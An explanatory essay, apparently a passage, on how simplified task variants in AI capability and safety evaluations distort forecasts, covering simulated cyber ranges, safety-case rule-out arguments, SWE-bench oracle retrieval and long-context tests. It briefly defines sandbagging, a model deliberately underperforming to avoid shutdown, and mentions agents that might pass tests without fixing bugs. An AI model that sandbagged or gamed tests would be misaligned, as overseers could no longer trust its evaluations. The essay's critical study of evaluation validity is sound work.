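# Easier task variants in AI capability and safety evaluations, and their effect on forecasts

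## What an easier task variant is and why evaluators use one

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Companies run these tests before they release a model, government bodies run them to judge risks to the public, and forecasters use the scores to estimate how fast AI is improving. Some tests concern dangerous capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm or help someone else do it. Evaluators can hardly test these directly, since they can't ask a model to hack a working hospital. Instead, they test a related task, usually an easier one, and companies and forecasters use the result to make claims about the harder task.

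In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, a report on its tests of a new model from Anthropic. One test used The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps. The Institute estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Governments fear the same kind of attack on a company that actively defends itself. The simulated network had no defenders and lacked protective software that real companies often run, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off an alarm. The Institute wrote that it could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

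The attack on a defended company is the *target task*, the real task that a claim or forecast is about. The simulated network is an *easier variant*, which leaves out some of the target task's difficulty so that people can run it, score it or afford it. A *proxy* is any measurement that stands for the target task. Easier variants are one kind of proxy, and a written quiz on network security would be another. An evaluator needs a *paired comparison* to learn how much the missing difficulty matters. This means testing the same models on the same or matched items under an easier and a harder condition. The Institute's account of The Last Ones lists the missing defences but gives no figure for how much they would lower the score.

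### What evaluators simplify, and why

An evaluator can make a task easier by changing the input, the form of the answer, the grader, the environment, the person who uses the model, or the choice of items. Many tests change several of these at once, usually for a good reason.

A programmer fixing a bug must first find the faulty files in a large code base, but one version of SWE-bench, a well-known coding test, supplies them. Researchers use the term *oracle retrieval* for giving the model exactly the material that the known solution uses. This saves the compute needed for the model to read everything, and it lets evaluators measure skill at repair separately from skill at search. Testers also shorten conversations. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) and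 found that 68% rely on single, isolated exchanges with the model. Real users go back and forth, but a single prompt takes little compute to run and anyone can repeat it exactly.

Evaluators usually simplify the answer format by replacing an *open-ended answer*, which the model writes itself, with a choice from a list. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that multiple-choice questions are easy to score, but models can game them and they rarely resemble real use. Free text is more realistic but takes more work to score.

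An easier variant can change how work is graded even when the required answer stays the same. In a shared software project, a maintainer (a person responsible for the project) reads each proposed change and decides whether to accept it, while a coding benchmark typically runs automated tests. Security evaluators favour capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must retrieve a string of characters hidden in a target system. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose such exercises in *Safety case template for frontier AI* partly because a program can score them immediately by checking whether the solver has the flag. Human judges are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another, but a program checks only the criteria that someone thought to specify.

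Evaluators change a task's surroundings mostly for legal and safety reasons. An unauthorised attack on a real company is a crime, and a model that goes wrong on a live system can hurt outsiders, so evaluators build a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where nothing the model does affects the outside world. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 tests of the behaviour of AI agents, which are models that take actions on their own. Of these tests, 34 use a sandbox and 26 restrict the agent's tools.

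Many evaluations leave out the person who would use the model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that people in safety tests mostly judge the model's output and seldom use the model to get something done. Yet many feared misuses involve a person and a model working together. The relevant measure for these is *uplift*, how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it, which Vaccaro and colleagues express as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. Measuring uplift takes volunteers, a control group and often months of work. Ethics also limits what evaluators can test, so even a trial in which novices do laboratory work has to give them something harmless to make. Removing the person does not always make the task easier, because a skilled user can help a model that gets stuck.

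Finally, evaluators choose the test items. Existing exam questions are free and come with checked answers, but they were written for another purpose. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's score on AIME problems would not predict how it does on problems with larger numbers. Selection can also lower scores. Goemans and colleagues warn that a company eager to release a model has an incentive to pick safety-test tasks that the model does badly on, because a low score is the result the company wants.

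All these changes can also help evaluators get a measurable signal. If every model fails a task, evaluators cannot tell from the scores which model is better or whether models have improved since last year. The AI Security Institute notes that two years before its Mythos Preview tests, the best models could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. They would all have scored zero on a defended network. Counting steps helps for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, never finished The Last Ones, but evaluators can still compare its average of 16 steps with Mythos Preview's 22. A variant can also become too easy to separate the strongest models, which is known as *saturation*. The Institute expects this to happen soon with undefended networks.

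### What a failed test shows, and what a passed one shows

A variant is strictly easier than the target task if any system that can do the target task can also do the variant. The Last Ones, which has no security team, is strictly easier than the same network with one added. A model that cannot take over the undefended network therefore cannot take over the defended one, but a model that can take over the first might still fail completely on the second. If the Institute had added defenders and changed nothing else, Mythos Preview should have succeeded in at most about 30% of attempts (a rough figure based on only ten attempts), and the true rate could have been zero.

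A little probability makes the asymmetry exact. Since success at the target implies success at the variant, the chance that a model can do the target, given that it has passed the variant, is

P(target | variant) = P(target) / P(variant).

Suppose an evaluator initially gives a model a 5% chance of being able to do the target task and a 50% chance of being able to do the variant. If the model passes the variant, the estimate for the target task rises from 5% to 10%. If the evaluator was already 90% sure that the model would pass, the estimate rises only to about 5.6%. In either case, a fail lowers it to zero. A pass on a variant that nearly every model passes therefore provides almost no evidence that the model can do the target task.

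*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 100% on separate exercises in network attack and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The same assessment found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular still concluded that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems. These findings are consistent because many real systems are not fully hardened. Passing an easier test is good evidence that a model can attack targets as weakly defended as those in the test. The AI Security Institute's conclusion about Mythos Preview covers targets of this kind: the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network.

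*Rule-in* means using a passed test to argue that a capability is present, and *rule-out* means using a failed test to argue that it is absent. Safety arguments have relied heavily on rule-out. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. The simplest form is an *inability* argument, which holds that the model is too weak to cause harm. In the process described by *Safety Cases* (2024), testers work out how a model could cause a disaster, then design proxy tasks such that a model unable to do them could not carry out the harmful plan either. If the model fails these tasks even after being trained on them, the developer may argue that it is safe. Goemans and colleagues use the term *substitution* for testing proxy tasks in place of the real capability. Their template has the developer state the assumption behind the substitution,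 which is that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world.

Companies already reason this way. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "Critical" level in its safety framework. The framework defines that level by attacks on hardened real-world targets. Because of Astra's strong scores in preliminary tests, OpenAI no longer had grounds for saying that the model couldn't carry out such attacks, so it tightened security around the model. It did not assert that Astra could carry them out. This is a sound use of a passed test, and it requires a weaker claim than ruling the capability in.

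### How the rule-out inference breaks

A model's failure on an easier variant is reassuring only if the variant is strictly easier than the real task, and evaluators seldom show that it is. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) make this point about dangerous-capability tests in general. Failure on a proxy is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. If there is a route to the harm that the testers missed, a model can fail the proxy and still be dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart argue that developers' safety plans rely on this assumption without stating it, and they want regulators to require developers to publish such assumptions, justify each one, and have outside experts review them. They think developers may be able to justify the assumption for human misuse, provided the testers understand the attack as well as the attackers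 do. They see no clear way to justify it for AI systems that act on their own, since such a system might succeed by means no human would use.

The template by Goemans and colleagues shows that a developer can at least state the assumption. But it requires only that performance on a proxy task correlate with the real capability, which is a weaker condition than the necessity Barnett and Thiergart ask for. A correlated test may rank models quite well and still miss a model that reaches the target capability another way. Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking proxies by experiment, on harmless tasks that resemble one another to a known degree. They suggest as an example that a proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That would be a real improvement on expert opinion alone, but it could leave up to three quarters of the variation unexplained,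 which is a lot for an argument that something cannot happen.

Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the office-computer part of the network, before reaching the industrial part, so the Institute warned against concluding that the model is bad at industrial attacks. An attacker who already had a way past the office computers would not face the obstacle that stopped the model.

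A variant that looks simpler can be harder if the simplification removes something useful. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) reports an experiment on agents that operate a phone. When the experimenters removed the screenshots from 200 test cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, but the rate at which agents failed to do anything useful rose from 35.3% to 77.0% because they could no longer see the screen. The drop in unsafe actions, taken alone, could be mistaken for an improvement in safety. Written questions about hacking have a similar defect, since a real intruder can run a command, read the error message and try again.

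Time also matters, and for a model, time largely means computation. The AI Security Institute stopped each run on its networks at 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. By July 2026, the Institute was advising people to consider the computing budget behind any estimate of a model's cyber risk, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

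Test results also depend on the evaluator's skill. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart give an example from CyberSecEval 2, an early security benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of software flaw. Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the software that provides a model with tools and organises its work, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several. Although the model is long out of date, the example is still relevant because an evaluator who had ruled out the capability based on the 5% result would have been badly wrong. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests establish lower bounds on what a model can do, never upper bounds. That is strictly right, but they qualify it for misuse. Evaluators who want to rule out misuse need only be better than the likely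 attackers at getting results out of the model, which is plausible against amateurs but much less so against a state.

### Quiet substitutions

Testing an easier variant is fine if evaluators disclose it. But readers may not be able to tell that the task was made easier, either because the change is described in the methods but not in the headline, or because nobody stated it anywhere.

Coverage of the successor to The Last Ones shows how the condition can be left out when a result is reported. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had broken into a harder simulated network in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted weaknesses, so it is much closer to the target task. The Institute said in its opening paragraphs that it had disabled the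 models' safeguards. Thesis9's news article *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) included that condition and added that no security team was watching and that a setup error had given the model a head start. Constantin (2026) covered the same result for The Next Web in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. That title includes none of the three conditions, and the article's short description mentions only the safeguards. According to Thesis9, the five hours in the title was the time of the fastest of twelve runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes.

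Companies do this as well as journalists. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, criticizes companies for testing models on narrow tasks such as multiple-choice science questions and then announcing that the models can "reason". It recommends asking what the company claims, what it tested, and whether the two match. Requiring test conditions to accompany a score wherever it appears would help when the evaluator recorded them, but not all evaluators do. Only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks in the review by Yu and colleagues explicitly state the risks they cover.

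Easier variants differ from three other problems that can distort a score. Contamination means that the model saw the test items during training and may remember the answers, however hard the items are. Sandbagging means that the model deliberately does worse than it could for strategic reasons, such as avoiding shutdown. Weak prompting means that the evaluator sets the right task but fails to bring out what the model can do.

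### Construct validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they cannot observe personality traits directly. They call the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure its *construct validity*. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, traces the idea to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, and finds that AI researchers often report benchmark results as if the score and the ability were the same thing. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) follows the measurement theorist Michael Kane in treating validity as a property of a proposed interpretation of a score, not of the test itself. For example, The Last Ones is a fair test of attacks on undefended networks but a doubtful test of attacks on defended ones.

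Bean and colleagues systematically reviewed how benchmark designers handle this. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers for language model benchmarks. The papers came from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. The search left 2,189 papers, which a language model narrowed to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read those, kept 445, and answered the same questions about each: what ability the benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks represented it, how the designers scored those tasks, and what they claimed.

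Of the papers, 53.4% gave any justification for treating the benchmark as a valid measure of its subject. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review is unclear about how many used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever items are easily available. In its results, 12.3% of benchmarks relied on convenience samples alone and "another 27.0%" used them in part, for a total of 39.3%, but its recommendations give the total as 27.0%. The shares are approximate, since a second reading of 46 papers produced only moderate agreement between reviewers (a kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The sample also leaves out tests that companies publish without peer review, which include many dangerous-capability evaluations.

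Yu and colleagues describe a "proxy-of-a-proxy" in safety tests. Designers first turn an abstract idea such as harm into a set of prompts, then turn the model's replies into a number. Only 38% of the benchmarks in the review base their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a societal standard. Without such a basis, a change in the score is hard to interpret. For example, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm users encounter.

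The most direct check on an easier variant is to compare it with something harder, but designers rarely do so. Bean and colleagues write that 31.2% of the papers they reviewed compared their results with a more realistic setting. The tallies in their appendix suggest that this figure is too high. It seems to combine 23 benchmarks that made such a comparison, such as setting a model's score on medical exam questions against its usefulness to doctors at work, with 119 that the reviewers judged to be realistic already.

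## Given the right files or a short document: tests that simplify the input

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that tests whether a language model can fix real software bugs. It compared how the same models did on the same bugs when given the files that needed fixing and when given files found by a keyword search. Claude 2, the Anthropic model that did best at the time, fixed more than twice as many bugs when it had the right files.

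### From a bug report to a hidden test

SWE-bench takes its tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user who finds a bug in a project describes it in an *issue*. A programmer who fixes the bug submits a *pull request*, a set of changes that the project can accept or reject. Jimenez and colleagues gathered about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved an issue, and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept only the pull requests that made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

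The model receives the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It writes a *patch*, a file listing the lines to remove and add. A program applies the patch and runs the tests that came with the human fix, which the model has not seen. The model resolves the issue only if the patch applies and every test passes. Typically about 50 of these tests also passed before the fix. They check that the patch has not broken something else.

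The average issue is 195 words long, while the average code base has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines. The human fix changes about 33 of those lines, usually in one or two files. No model in 2023 could take in a whole code base at once, so the experimenters had to choose which files to show it.

The experimenters chose which files to show the model in two ways. The first used BM25, a standard keyword search formula that ranks files by the words they share with the issue, giving more weight to rare words. The experimenters filled the model's input with the top-ranked files until they reached a length limit. In the second, called oracle retrieval, they showed the model exactly the files that the human fix had changed. They described oracle retrieval as less realistic, since an engineer may not know in advance which files to change.

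Claude 2 resolved 1.96% of the issues with BM25 (about 45) and 4.8% with the oracle (about 110). The oracle removed two difficulties. First, the right files no longer had to be found. With room for 27,000 tokens of code, BM25 found every file the fix required in about 40% of tasks and none of them in almost half. Second, the oracle left out irrelevant files, which made the right ones harder to use. When Jimenez and colleagues raised BM25's limit from 13,000 tokens to 50,000, the average share of the right files it found rose from 30% to 51%, but Claude 2's success rate fell from 1.96% to 1.22%. Cutting the oracle files down to the lines around the human fix raised Claude 2's success rate from 4.8% to 5.9%.

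The oracle also changed how models compared with one another. Jimenez and colleagues trained their own model, SWE-Llama, on examples in which every file shown needed editing. Its larger version resolved 91 issues with the oracle, compared with Claude 2's 110. With BM25 it resolved 0.70%, about a third of Claude 2's rate. Anyone who saw only the oracle scores would have thought the two models close. SWE-Llama had learned to edit whatever files it was shown, which helps only when the files that don't need editing have already been removed.

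The first version of the paper's abstract gave Claude 2's score as 4.8% and said that the model had an oracle retriever. Later versions give 1.96% and don't mention retrieval. Either figure is a fair choice, depending on the purpose. The 4.8% figure is stronger evidence that models in 2023 were bad at fixing bugs, because Claude 2 failed at 95% of the tasks even when given the right files. The 1.96% figure is a better estimate of how well a model would do on the task as a programmer meets it. But using 4.8% as the 2023 starting point for comparison with a later system that had to find its own files understates by more than half how many times better the later system is.

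### When agents do their own searching

Jimenez and colleagues left agents to future work. An agent working on a SWE-bench task can list folders, search for a word, open a file, run the code, read the error and try again. The benchmark then measures search too, and the evaluator no longer needs to choose between an oracle and BM25. *Oracle-SWE* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes GPT-5 as having saturated SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had screened for solvable issues, with a success rate above 70%. Some of the rise in scores comes from better models, so it doesn't measure the value of search alone.

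Researchers still give coding systems perfect information, but now mostly to find out which part of the job holds them back. *Beyond Localization* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested three repair systems on the same 300 issues, all using DeepSeek-V3. Each system finds the relevant code, assembles it into a prompt and writes a patch, in that fixed order. A second run supplied the exact files and lines that the human fix had changed, but not the fix itself. The success rate rose from 28.0% to 40.3% for Agentless, from 29.3% to 43.0% for KGCompass, and from 32.7% to 39.0% for ExpeRepair.

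Each system still failed on most issues after being told where the bug was. This is partly because the systems were already fairly good at searching. Without help, they had at least one correct file among their candidates in 65% to 85% of tasks. Even when they found some of the correct lines unaided, they resolved only 35% to 46% of the issues.

The help also made some results worse. With it, Agentless failed on 9 issues that it had solved unaided, KGCompass on 13 and ExpeRepair on 24. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since a model can write a different patch each time it runs. But Jimenez and colleagues had already pointed out that the files a fix changes may not include everything a programmer must read to understand the bug. An oracle that hides other code can therefore make a task harder, so it would be a mistake to treat oracle retrieval as strictly easier in the way a rule-out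 argument requires.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the value of the hint depended heavily on how it was presented. When they put all three systems' evidence into the same prompt format, the same location information added 1.3 percentage points for Agentless and 33.3 for KGCompass. Supplying the right lines therefore does not make a task easier by a fixed amount.

Li and colleagues tested more kinds of help. They gave a simple agent, equipped with a command line and a text editor, up to five pieces of perfect information about each bug:

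- *edit location*: the code that the human fix changed
- *execution context*: the chain of function calls that leads to the error, with the surrounding code
- *API usage*: the functions that the human fix calls, and how it calls them
- *reproduction test*: the tests that fail because of the bug and must pass after the fix
- *regression test*: the tests that already pass and must keep passing

They added this information to the agent's instructions and told the agent to trust it. Besides SWE-bench Verified, they used two harder benchmarks from 2025, SWE-bench-Live and SWE-bench-Pro.

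Every kind of information helped. The reproduction test helped most on every benchmark and the regression test least. Edit location, the closest to what the 2023 oracle supplied, ranked fourth out of five on the two newer benchmarks, though it did better on Verified. On the Python part of SWE-bench-Pro, GPT-5 resolved 80.0% of issues when it had the edit location and the reproduction test, but only 34.1% when it had the edit location and the execution context. With all five kinds of information, the agent resolved at least 97% of issues in each of the four combinations of model and benchmark that Li and colleagues tried.

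That 97% should be interpreted with caution because the reproduction tests are the same tests that decide whether the agent has succeeded. Li and colleagues worried that agents might cheat by satisfying the tests without fixing the bug, but found no such cases in the 50 patches they read. Even an agent that doesn't cheat, however, benefits greatly from being able to run the grading test, see it fail and revise until it passes. A programmer working from a user's vague complaint has no such test. The result is therefore good evidence that the five pieces contain nearly everything needed to fix these bugs, but poor evidence of how often an agent would fix them alone.

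A second experiment was closer to real conditions. A stronger model had to work out each piece of information itself and pass it to a weaker model, which then tried to fix the bug. GPT-5 helped GPT-4o on Verified, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped GPT-5 on the other benchmarks. The table shows how many percentage points the weaker model gained over working alone, on 100 issues from each benchmark.

| Information passed on | Verified | Live | Pro (Python) | Pro (Go) |
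|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction test | 26 | 24 | 28 | 19 |
| Execution context | 14 | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| API usage | 8 | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Edit location | 12 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Regression test | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

With only 100 issues, gaps of a few points could be chance, but the reproduction test's lead is too large and consistent to be. These agents can mostly find the code, but they have more trouble working out from a loosely worded issue exactly what is going wrong. In 2026, giving an agent the right files removes a fairly small part of the difficulty. An unusually precise bug report or an attached failing test may remove much more, though the evaluator who provides it probably wouldn't think of it as an oracle.

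### One planted sentence

Evaluators can also simplify the input by keeping it short, or by making it long in a way that adds very little difficulty. A model's *context window* is the amount of text it can take in at once. According to *Context Rot*, a report from Chroma, which builds retrieval software, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached a million tokens in early 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 later offered ten million. A million tokens is enough for several long novels. The target task is to read that much and reason about it, as a lawyer does with a case file, and the size of the window alone does not show whether a model can do this.

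The usual check has been the *needle in a haystack* test, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester plants one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. The tester then repeats this with different text lengths and needle positions. The resulting grid of scores shows whether the model overlooks things in longer texts or in the middle of a text.

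*Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reproduces the wording of one very simple version of the needle-in-a-haystack test. The haystack repeats a few short sentences, beginning "The grass is green. The sky is blue." The needle gives a seven-digit "magic number" for a random label, and the question asks for the number for that label. The question uses almost the same words as the needle, and nothing else in the text looks like an answer, so a model can succeed by matching strings without understanding the text.

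The same paper includes a test of an experimental kind of model whose internal state the researchers can track exactly. After at most 21 repetitions of the filler following the needle, the state stops changing, so the model must give the same answer however much more filler the tester adds. A score at a million tokens would contain no information beyond the score at a much shorter length. Ordinary models don't have this exact property, but the example shows that the length of an input is a bad measure of its difficulty.

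Chroma observes that because models score nearly perfectly on needle tests, people often assume they perform equally well on all long inputs. It tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Chroma has a commercial interest in this finding, since customers who doubt long context windows have more reason to buy retrieval software, but other researchers have found the same thing.

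Developers still publish needle scores. *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026), which documents a family of models released in April 2026, gives results for lengths from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with 15 needle positions at each length. It reports strong recall for the best model across most of that range, but warns that the test's contrived structure can limit what it reveals about practical work.

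### Longer texts that are actually harder

Two well-known successors to the needle test each removed one of its shortcuts. RULER, from 2024, varies the number and type of needles and adds tasks that depend on the whole text, such as finding the most frequent words. NoLiMa, from 2025, keeps the single needle but removes most of the words it shares with the question. For instance, the needle might be a sentence about a character who lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who has been to Paris. The model then has to connect the two through general knowledge instead of matching words. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a stricter adaptation of NoLiMa in which the model must also cite the line that supports its answer, so that a lucky guess does not count as reading.

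In 2026 developers have mostly quoted results on MRCR v2, which *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes. The model sees a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, and it must reproduce one particular reply. In the eight-needle version, the user might ask for a poem about the sea eight times, and the model might have to reproduce the fifth poem. All eight poems fit the description and only their order distinguishes them, so the model can't succeed by finding the one sentence that looks out of place.

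Early MRCR scores for models with million-token windows varied widely. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), a comparison from March, gives 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 between 512,000 and a million. By September the test was nearly saturated. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports 96.3% between 512,000 and a million tokens and 100% between 256,000 and 512,000, up from 73.8% and 91.5% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI might have "vanquished" one of the long-standing problems with long inputs.

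Astra can evidently find a passage among near-copies in a very long text and reproduce it, which models could not do reliably at the start of the year. But the answer to an MRCR question appears in the text in one piece, so a model does not have to combine facts from different places or check that something is absent.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) describes a test that requires more checking. The model receives a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, or 128,000 tokens, and must find the one place where five consecutive strings are in alphabetical order. A harder version adds eight decoys, either scattered through the list or clustered around the answer. Each decoy is a run of five strings with a single pair out of order. Jain and Velingker repeated these tests with the words of real documents, some as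 long as 365,000 tokens. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each model at its high reasoning setting.

| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, no decoys | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Random strings, scattered decoys | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Random strings, clustered decoys | 98 | 70 | 64 |
| Real documents, no decoys | 61 | 36 | 6 |
| Real documents, scattered decoys | 49 | 36 | 11 |
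| Real documents, clustered decoys | 93 | 68 | 56 |

Eight scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score from 97% to 1% without changing the length of the input. Moving the same decoys next to the answer restored its score. Jain and Velingker suggest that the cluster forms a distinctive region that the model can find, which would make the task a needle test again.

The collapse is less general than it looks. In real documents, the scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 12 points, made no difference to GPT-5.4's, and coincided with a slightly higher score for Gemini. The experimenters also limited each answer, including the model's reasoning, to 16,000 tokens, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. When they allowed GPT-5.4 128,000 tokens, its score on random strings without decoys rose from 62% to 92%. It still did much worse on the harder variants at every limit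 they tried. With the higher limit, it scored 10% on a list of 60,000 shorter strings that took up as many tokens as the longer ones. The tests cover models from early 2026, so they don't settle how Astra would do. Any of these models could also write a short program to find the answer if the experimenters let it run code.

Other work supports the view that the filler in a long text matters more than the text's length. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports that when harmless filler was gradually replaced with misleading passages, the first 10% caused most of the drop in performance, and replacing more made little further difference. A test with no misleading filler is therefore unusually easy, since few real collections of documents are free of passages that resemble the answer.

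Zhao and colleagues found something similar in code. They gave each system ten attempts at every issue and added different material to the prompt. One system, Agentless, solved 51.0% of issues with its usual prompt and 50.0% with a long block of meaningless filler added. When they replaced the filler with an equally long block of evidence about a different bug in the same project, it solved 21.0%. Shorter blocks of wrong evidence lowered its score by only 2 to 4 points.

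*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compares how the same 26 models answer ordinary questions about documents when given 32,000 and 128,000 tokens of material. The median model lost 10.4 percentage points of accuracy at the greater length. Three large Llama models lost more than 25 points each, and one model lost nothing. Many models also became more likely to invent answers about things that the documents never mentioned. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from about 42% to 54%. A buyer who tried that model on a short document would greatly overestimate how well it handles a long one, and models vary too much for a standard adjustment to correct the error.

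### Fixing a bug in one long read

Coding agents fix bugs in code bases of hundreds of thousands of lines. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (Raju, Ji and colleagues, February 2026) examines whether they read all that code. Both parts of the study use the same 100 issues from SWE-bench Verified.

In one part of the study, the researchers ran models inside mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent that works only through typed commands. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, resolved 31% of the issues, DeepSeek-R1 resolved 30.3%, and Qwen3-32B resolved 15.2%. Successful runs accumulated an average of about 8,500 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 and 8,900 for Qwen3-32B, while failed runs averaged about 15,600 and 17,600. The agents looked at only a few small pieces of a huge code base. The study concludes that success on SWE-bench is not evidence of long-context reasoning, and its token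 counts support this convincingly.

In the other part, the researchers removed the agent and deliberately made the input long. They ranked pieces of code with BM25, included every file changed in the human fix, and filled the prompt to 64,000 or 128,000 tokens. The model then had one chance to write a patch. This is oracle retrieval with a lot of other code left in. At 64,000 tokens, the easier length, Qwen3-Coder-30B resolved 7% of the issues and GPT-5-nano resolved none. Some patches had line numbers that did not match the code, and others tried to change files that did not exist.

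GPT-5-nano scored 31% when it had to find the files and 0% when it was given them. In 2023, by contrast, supplying the files had more than doubled Claude 2's score. Raju and colleagues attribute GPT-5-nano's result to the length of the input and conclude that the task exceeded what current models can reason about at once.

Their experiment can't quite support that. The single-shot condition lengthened the input, but it also took away the command line and the chance to run the code or correct a mistake. The model also had to write the patch by hand, including line numbers, which even a person who understood the bug perfectly might get wrong on a first attempt. To separate these causes, the researchers would have needed a third condition, with one attempt at a patch and only the right files in a short prompt. If GPT-5-nano had also scored close to zero there, length would not explain the low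 score. GPT-5-nano is also the only model they ran both ways, although the paper says that "the same models" did much better as agents.

The token counts have a similar weakness. Failed runs were longer than successful ones, but an agent keeps trying for longer on a hard bug, so the bug's difficulty could explain both the length and the failure. The single-shot result also may not hold for larger models. Raju and colleagues cite a similar test, LongSWE-Bench, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 22% of the tasks.

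How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know whether an AI system can fix bugs in a large code base should look at the agent's score, since real programmers also search and read selectively. Developers seem to agree. When OpenAI announced Astra's near-perfect MRCR scores, it also announced that Astra can keep notes in Codex, its coding tool, and search the earlier parts of a long session when its context window fills up. But an agent's SWE-bench score would be of very little use to someone who wants a model to read 500 pages of contracts and notice that two clauses conflict, because there may be no keyword to search for.

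The original SWE-bench experiment is still useful, even with models this old, because Jimenez and colleagues changed the input in steps and published every score. Claude 2 fixed 1.96% of the bugs when given files found by search, 4.8% when given the right files, and 5.9% when given little more than the right lines. Better search would have helped, but the model would still have failed on more than nine in ten bugs. If it had scored high with the right files and low without them, the remedy would have been to improve the search tool or have someone who knows the code point to the file. Supplying or shortening the input is a good way to diagnose a failure if the evaluator reports both scores and changes only one thing between them.

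## Multiple-choice questions in place of open answers

A model answering a multiple-choice question is given the correct answer along with a few wrong ones and only has to pick. This makes the answer easy to score, but people who ask a chatbot for help don't usually supply candidate answers. For most uses the target task is to write an answer, and the multiple-choice question appears to be an easier variant of it.

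### Choosing an answer and producing one

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, formally state the difference between open-answer and multiple-choice tests. Let *Q* be a question and *A*(*Q*) the set of all correct answers to it, in every acceptable wording. In an open-answer test, the model sees only *Q* and writes a response *R*, and the grader must decide whether *R* belongs to *A*(*Q*). This is hard to automate because people can phrase a correct answer in many ways. A multiple-choice test avoids this problem by showing the model *Q* with one correct answer, *a*, and several wrong answers, or distractors. The grader then only has to check whether the model picked *a*.

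Multiple-choice questions are easier to grade than open-ended ones, but they also change the task. The model has to pick the correct answer from the options given instead of producing one. It can do this using any difference between the correct and incorrect options, including differences unrelated to the question.

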